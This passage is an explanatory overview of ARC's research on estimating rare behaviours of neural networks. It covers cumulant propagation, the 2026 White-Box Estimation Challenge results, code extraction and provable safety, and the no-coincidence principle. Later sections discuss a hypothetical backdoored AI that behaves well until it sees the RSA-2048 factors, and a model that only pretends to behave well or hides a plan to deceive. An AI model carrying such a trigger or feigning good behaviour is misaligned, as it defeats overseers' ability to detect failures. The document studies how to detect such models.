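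ARC cares most about rare events, and the algorithm's advantage was larger for these. The team changed the last step of networks with four hidden layers so that each output was 1 if a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, then estimated how often it was 1. Sampling allows 5,695 runs for the same amount of arithmetic, so it is worse than guessing zero for events rarer than about one in 5,700. The algorithm's error was below 30% for events with a probability of one in 570,000, and it was more accurate than every alternative tested until the probability fell to nearly one in 57 million.

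All of these comparisons count arithmetic operations rather than running time. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimised them for real hardware. Most of the running time goes on steps that account for only a small share of the arithmetic, and the researchers expect better code to fix this.

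Depth is a more basic problem. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows no faster than (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, n the width and K the highest order tracked, and their measurements roughly agree. Sampling's error, by contrast, does not grow with depth. In narrow, deep networks, tracking higher orders can make the estimate worse because the corrections become unreliable. Wu and colleagues don't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling on very deep random networks, or on narrow ones when the required error is tiny.

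### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

To find better methods for deep networks, ARC ran a public contest in 2026 with AIcrowd, which hosts machine learning competitions. Contestants wrote programs that received the weights of random ReLU networks and estimated the average value of each neuron in the last layer. The score was the squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget used, with a minimum of 10%. Contestants could use any method, including sampling. The organisers wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that they "strongly expect" the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

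A warm-up round used networks with eight layers and a width of 256. The best entries appeared to combine variants of ARC's third-order algorithm with small trained networks that took the cumulants as inputs. Phase 1, which opened on 18 June, kept the width at 256 and raised the depth to 32 layers (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026). The compute budget was enough to run each network about 65,000 times.

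AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods in Phase 1 "tended to be based on variations of sampling". Many of them ran the network on inputs chosen to cover the possibilities more evenly than random ones would. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's survey of the published write-ups compiled with the help of a language model, describes a team called Puffi that tried both sampling and a mechanistic method, which reasons from the network's weights. The mechanistic method cut the error of ARC's third-order algorithm by 77%, but its error was still about eight times that of running the same networks on evenly spaced inputs. Puffi's higher-scoring entry ran the network on such inputs and then corrected the result with a mechanistic estimate of the early layers, which reduced the error by a further 18%.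 This suggests that reasoning from the weights can improve a sampling estimate even when it is less accurate on its own.

*Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026) examines why mechanistic methods fell behind. Pepper's own entry had 3.9 times the error of sampling for the same amount of arithmetic, or 7.9 times if the sampler skips neurons that never activate. When Pepper supplied the method with the true averages and covariances at every layer, it beat sampling by a factor of 4.7, so the difficulty was keeping them accurate through 32 layers. Tracking all the third-order cumulants would have helped, but that alone would have required between 1.4 and 3.4 times the whole compute budget.

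Another team admitted in *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* that it had misread a table comparing analytic methods with sampling, thought the analytic methods were doing better, and so spent most of its effort on them.

For Phase 2, which closed on 17 October, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower (width 1,024, depth 16), partly to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive, which it did. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo, a contestant ranked around tenth, reports a measured score about 200 times better than that of pure sampling. ARC's published third-order algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the budget for networks of this shape. 504aldo, who had Claude write all the code, reorganised the calculation to use about a quarter of the budget. The leading entries scored even better, but their methods were not public at the time. No official list of winners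 for either phase seems to have appeared by early December.

The results follow the ratio of depth to width, as the conjectured error formula would suggest:

| Width | Layers | Layers ÷ width | Better method | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2 | 1/128 | Cumulant propagation, about 1,000-fold | Wu and colleagues |
| 256 | 4 | 1/64 | Cumulant propagation, 10- to 100-fold | Wu and colleagues |
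| 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | Cumulant propagation, about 200-fold | 504aldo |
| 256 | 8 | 1/32 | Sampling overtakes the fourth-order version | Wu and colleagues |
| 256 | 32 | 1/8 | Sampling, about 8-fold | jamesrahenry |

The rows are only roughly comparable, since the contest figures come from participants' own algorithms and the 200-fold figure also reflects how much of the budget each method used. In Phase 1, many contestants worked for several months with AI assistance but did not produce a mechanistic method that beats sampling for deep networks of moderate width. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which fixes the depth and lets the width grow, or refute ARC's prediction about the best possible algorithm, which someone may still find.

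### Trained networks

Every network in the contest had random weights, unlike the trained networks that people use. ARC started with random weights because every network has them before training begins, and it hopes to update its estimates as training proceeds. Its current algorithms can't do this because they assume that low-order cumulants matter most. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and an algorithm would have to identify which ones to track.

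Wu and colleagues saw signs of this problem when they used their estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. The training worked but was slightly less efficient than the ordinary method. They suggest the estimates may have become less accurate as the small network's weights stopped being random. In 2025, ARC also reported substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the second set of weights is trained, but had not solved even that case.

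Trained networks are hard to analyse even when they are tiny. Hilton (2026) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. ARC put substantial effort into another with 432 weights but failed to understand it fully. By comparison, ARC can estimate the average output of a random network with about 330,000 weights (four hidden layers of width 256) far more efficiently than sampling can. Fully understanding a network is harder than estimating one average, but the random network is also easier in an important way, because its weights contain no learned structure for the estimate to miss.

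## Do heuristic arguments remove the need to turn a network into code?

Training leaves structure in a network's weights, and supporters of code extraction want to write that structure out as an ordinary program. If ARC's approach works, nobody will need such a program to estimate how often a network fails. Anyone who wants a guarantee will still need the program, and will have to either prove that it matches the network or run it in the network's place. So far, neither ARC's approach nor code extraction works on a large language model.

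### The case for extracting code

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argued that the only path to guaranteed control of very capable AI is to build systems that provably meet human-specified requirements. In his talk *Provably Safe AI* (2023), Tegmark said that harm from a superintelligent adversary should be impossible under the laws of physics, because trying to prevent it is not enough. An estimate doesn't meet that standard, however accurate it is.

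Bayesian Investor's *Provably Safe AI* (2023) describes a plan in which developers train a network as usual, then use interpretability tools to translate what it has learned into more traditional software. Trustworthy AI systems then prove that the software has the required safety properties. Tegmark and Omohundro also suggest requiring an AI that nobody understands to supply a safety proof with each action it recommends. This would avoid the translation step, but someone would have to formally define what counts as a safe action.

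Tegmark was also part of the team behind MIPS, an early system that extracted code automatically. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested it on 62 small tasks, such as adding binary numbers. For each task, MIPS trained a very small recurrent network, which reads a list one item at a time and keeps a memory between steps. In the addition network, MIPS found that about 10,000 recorded memory states fell into four tight clusters, because the network was storing two bits, the output digit and the carry. MIPS replaced the clusters with pairs of bits, tabulated how the bits changed at each step, and searched for short formulas that reproduced the table. It then produced a few lines of Python that add column by column and carry.

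MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo failed. GPT-4 Turbo, which had to write a program from examples alone, solved 30. MIPS failed when the memory states were too noisy to convert to whole numbers, or when the network calculated with continuous quantities.

Michaud and colleagues also used the verification tool Dafny to prove that the extracted program adds any two binary numbers correctly. The proof covers only the program, so the network could still give different answers on untested inputs.

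Three 2026 papers describe ways to extract code from transformers. *Weights to Code* obtains readable programs from a transformer built for the purpose. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* rewrites normally trained transformers in a variant of RASP, a small programming language designed to mirror a transformer's operations. A full translation can be exponentially long, so the method prunes and simplifies it. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* uses a language model to write candidate programs for each attention head in state-of-the-art language models, then keeps the program that fits best. The researchers could replace heads with these programs without substantially changing the model's behaviour, but the rest of the model was still a network.

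Once the code exists, AI can help prove things about it. Tegmark and Omohundro expected advances in automated theorem proving and interpretability to make provably safe systems increasingly routine to build. But even if AI makes proofs about the code easier, they don't show that the code matches the network.

Developers could avoid the matching problem by discarding the network and running the extracted program. That works for binary addition, but a program that replaced a language model would have to contain everything the model had learned about language and the world. If the program were as large and complicated as the weights, proving useful properties of it might be no easier than proving them for the network.

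### How the two approaches compare

| | Code extraction | Heuristic arguments |
|---|---|---|
| What it produces | A program, ideally a readable one | Advice that may be as large as the network |
| Who must understand the result | People, or at least a proof checker | Only the estimator |
| Strength of the assurance | A guarantee about the code, which covers the network only if someone proves that they match | An estimate that new arguments can revise |
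| What someone has to find first | The program, a proof about it and a proof of the match | The advice, and an estimator that can use it |

ARC does not appear to have published a position on code extraction. *Competing with sampling* says that networks will generally contain structures too complex for people to understand fully. So a program short enough to read would probably leave out much of what a large network does. ARC's doubts about proofs also apply to showing that a program matches a network, because proving that the two agree means bounding the errors between them. But ARC's point about human understanding does not count against unreadable code that only machines check.

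The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) advice may itself consist of programs. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* discusses AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. A short program containing the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed can regenerate all its weights, but only by repeating the training. Progressively longer programs might regenerate them faster. ARC's current best guess is that a series of such programs could serve as the advice. They would describe how to produce the network, unlike extracted code, which would do the network's job.

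The two approaches could also work together. Suppose someone extracts a program and proves that it never takes a forbidden action. The network can then take a forbidden action only on inputs where it disagrees with the program, so its failure rate is at most the rate of disagreement. That rate may be too low to measure by sampling, but a heuristic argument might be able to estimate it. The estimate would replace the proof that the program matches the network, which is the step ARC's doubts apply to most directly. Nobody seems to have tried this, and ARC's current algorithms, which do best on wide random networks, are not ready for it.

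Even a correct estimate of the disagreement rate could miss a deliberate trigger. David Matolcsi, a researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, left because he had become very sceptical of its plan. He recalls an old example of Christiano's, in which an AI behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. The AI could check the factors by multiplying them. The right factors are astronomically unlikely to appear in any realistic distribution of test inputs, so the estimated risk would be close to zero, and training the model to reduce it would change almost nothing. A proof that covered every input would cover this one too. According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledged the problem with its estimates and expected to need more sophisticated methods, but had not proposed a solution.

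### Does every regularity have an explanation?

When Christiano returned to ARC in August 2026, he wrote that its plan rests mainly on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. For example, someone might expect a search algorithm to succeed 1% of the time and find that it succeeds 99% of the time. Christiano argues that in essentially every such case, people have eventually understood the mechanism well enough to predict roughly what they observed.

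The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls a version of this idea the no-coincidence principle: if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, there should be some explanation, even if it fell short of a proof.

*A computational no-coincidence principle* (Neyman, 2025) turns the principle into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which never give the same output for two different inputs. Each circuit maps 3n bits to 3n bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and a random output does so with probability 1/1,024, so about a thousand of those inputs should produce such an output. The probability that none do is roughly e^(−2ⁿ), or about one in 10⁴⁴⁵ for n = 10. But a circuit that flips every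 bit has this property, because it turns the final zeros into ones.

The conjecture is that there is a fast verifier, a program that reads a circuit and a piece of advice and accepts or rejects them. For every circuit with the coincidence, some reasonably short advice must make the verifier accept. For 99% of random circuits, no advice may do so. ("Fast" and "reasonably short" mean that the running time and the length grow at most polynomially with the size of the circuit.)

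If the conjecture required 100% instead of 99%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, meaning that every logical formula with no solution has a short proof that it has none. ARC, like most complexity theorists, thinks NP = coNP is false. At 99%, the verifier only has to detect structure that could produce the coincidence, and it may wrongly accept a few circuits.

ARC has tested small circuits with this property and always found an obvious reason for it, but this is weak evidence about large circuits. In the comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC acknowledges that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. ARC also suspects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. A convincing refutation might lead ARC to change its research direction.

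Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, proposed a version of the conjecture for neural networks. Using an approximation for wide networks, they showed that a random network gives nearly independent outputs for different inputs exactly when its activation function has an average value of zero over inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution. Tanh meets this condition, but ReLU meets it only if one subtracts about 0.40 from its output.

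Dunbar and Aaronson's coincidence is that none of the 2ⁿ inputs made of +1s and −1s makes all n outputs negative. As stated, this doesn't seem rare enough. In a random network, each input has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of making all the outputs negative, so one such input is expected, and about 37% of random networks would have none by chance. The verifier would have to accept all of those networks, but the conjecture allows it to accept only 1% of random networks. Checking only half of the outputs would make the coincidence rare. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true.

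One commenter on Neyman's post objected that many mathematical facts are true for no reason, such as a simple program happening to stop after exactly 100 steps. ARC replied that the principle doesn't cover such facts. Ten bits can specify any one of 1,024 possibilities, and if each has a 1% chance of showing some pattern, about ten will show it by luck. Only coincidences that occur far more often than expected by chance need a reason.

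Matolcsi offers the Hadamard conjecture as a harder case. The conjecture is that for every multiple of four, there is a square grid with that many rows, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but ARC's researchers could not find a simple argument for it. Matolcsi says this more or less commits ARC to believing that either the conjecture is false or it has a simple explanation nobody has found.

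Dmitry Vaintrob, who spent about three months at ARC on a work trial, at first rejected the idea of heuristic arguments. He thought logic and statistics were separate subjects, and that the twin prime argument happened to use both without showing that one theory could cover them. In 2025, after a conversation with Aaronson, he wrote that he had been wrong. If surprising behaviour in circuits always has a reason, some reasons will be logical and others statistical. For example, a circuit may always output 0 because part of it searches for counterexamples to a true theorem, or because it outputs 1 only if a random-looking 100-bit code comes out as all zeros, which almost never happens.

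Vaintrob did not withdraw all his criticisms, and he still expects some reasons to be unprovable and others to be impossible to find without a secret key. ARC's answer to the first point is that a heuristic argument doesn't have to be a proof. Vaintrob also wanted ARC to spend less time on universal questions about logic and more on particular systems, and its later work on random networks moves in that direction.

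### Can anyone find the explanations?

Christiano's second bet is that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it. Training finds the behaviour, and ARC hopes to find the advice in a similar way. Under the "train and explain" version of its matching sampling principle, every training procedure has a companion procedure that produces suitable advice and takes at most a constant factor longer than training. If producing the advice took as long as training, the total time would double, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

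Cryptography is one reason to doubt this bet. As *A Mike's-Eye View* explains, most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody with realistic computing power could learn more from the scrambled code than from its inputs and outputs. A network is a program too, and a scrambled one would still have an explanation, namely the original program, but nobody could recover it from the weights. Extracting code from the finished weights would fail for the same reason.

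ARC proposes to watch the training and record each piece of structure as it forms, before anything can hide it. This requires access from the start of training. Matolcsi says that a company might only be fine-tuning a model it had trained years earlier, in which case ARC might have to ask it to train a new one from scratch. ARC also doesn't yet know how to recognise structure as it forms or turn it into advice. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

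Matolcsi worries most about facts that a network has picked up from its data. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and nothing inside the network explains those events. Any explanation of the network therefore has to include some facts as unexplained assumptions. But if "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to" can be one of those assumptions, the explanation is useless for detecting a model that is only pretending to behave well.

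Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC now separates the two cases more clearly. It wants to explain everything that is pure computation and accept only facts about the data as starting points, preferring the simplest facts that suffice. For example, "Obama follows Barack" is simple and takes up very few of a model's parameters. But "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so ARC's preference for simple facts would rule it out. The answer is reasonable in principle, but ARC has not yet tested it on a trained model.

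Matolcsi also feared that the search for explanations would focus on the wrong things. A model might encode the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. A program searching for the best explanation could use all its compute rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the part of the model that plans a deception. In 2025, ARC had no solution. Christiano now says that ARC no longer needs to choose what to explain. The advice should describe all the structure that training has put into the model, and the estimator can work out unstructured details when someone asks about them. This makes the task larger, since the advice for a model with a trillion weights might need about a trillion numbers.

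A model's success may also depend on things outside it, such as a calculator or the internet. Christiano plans to learn facts like "the calculator gives correct answers" from data and use them in the explanation. He says this part has had less attention, and that if ARC fails, it will probably also fail in closed settings where everything is computation.

Christiano thinks the first bet is very likely to succeed but gives the second less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. In 2025, Matolcsi put that chance at roughly zero, though he thought the research had a decent chance of producing something useful along the way. Christiano considers the attempt worthwhile because success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. He thinks that if the plan is going to fail, there is a significant chance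 ARC will find out within six to twelve months.
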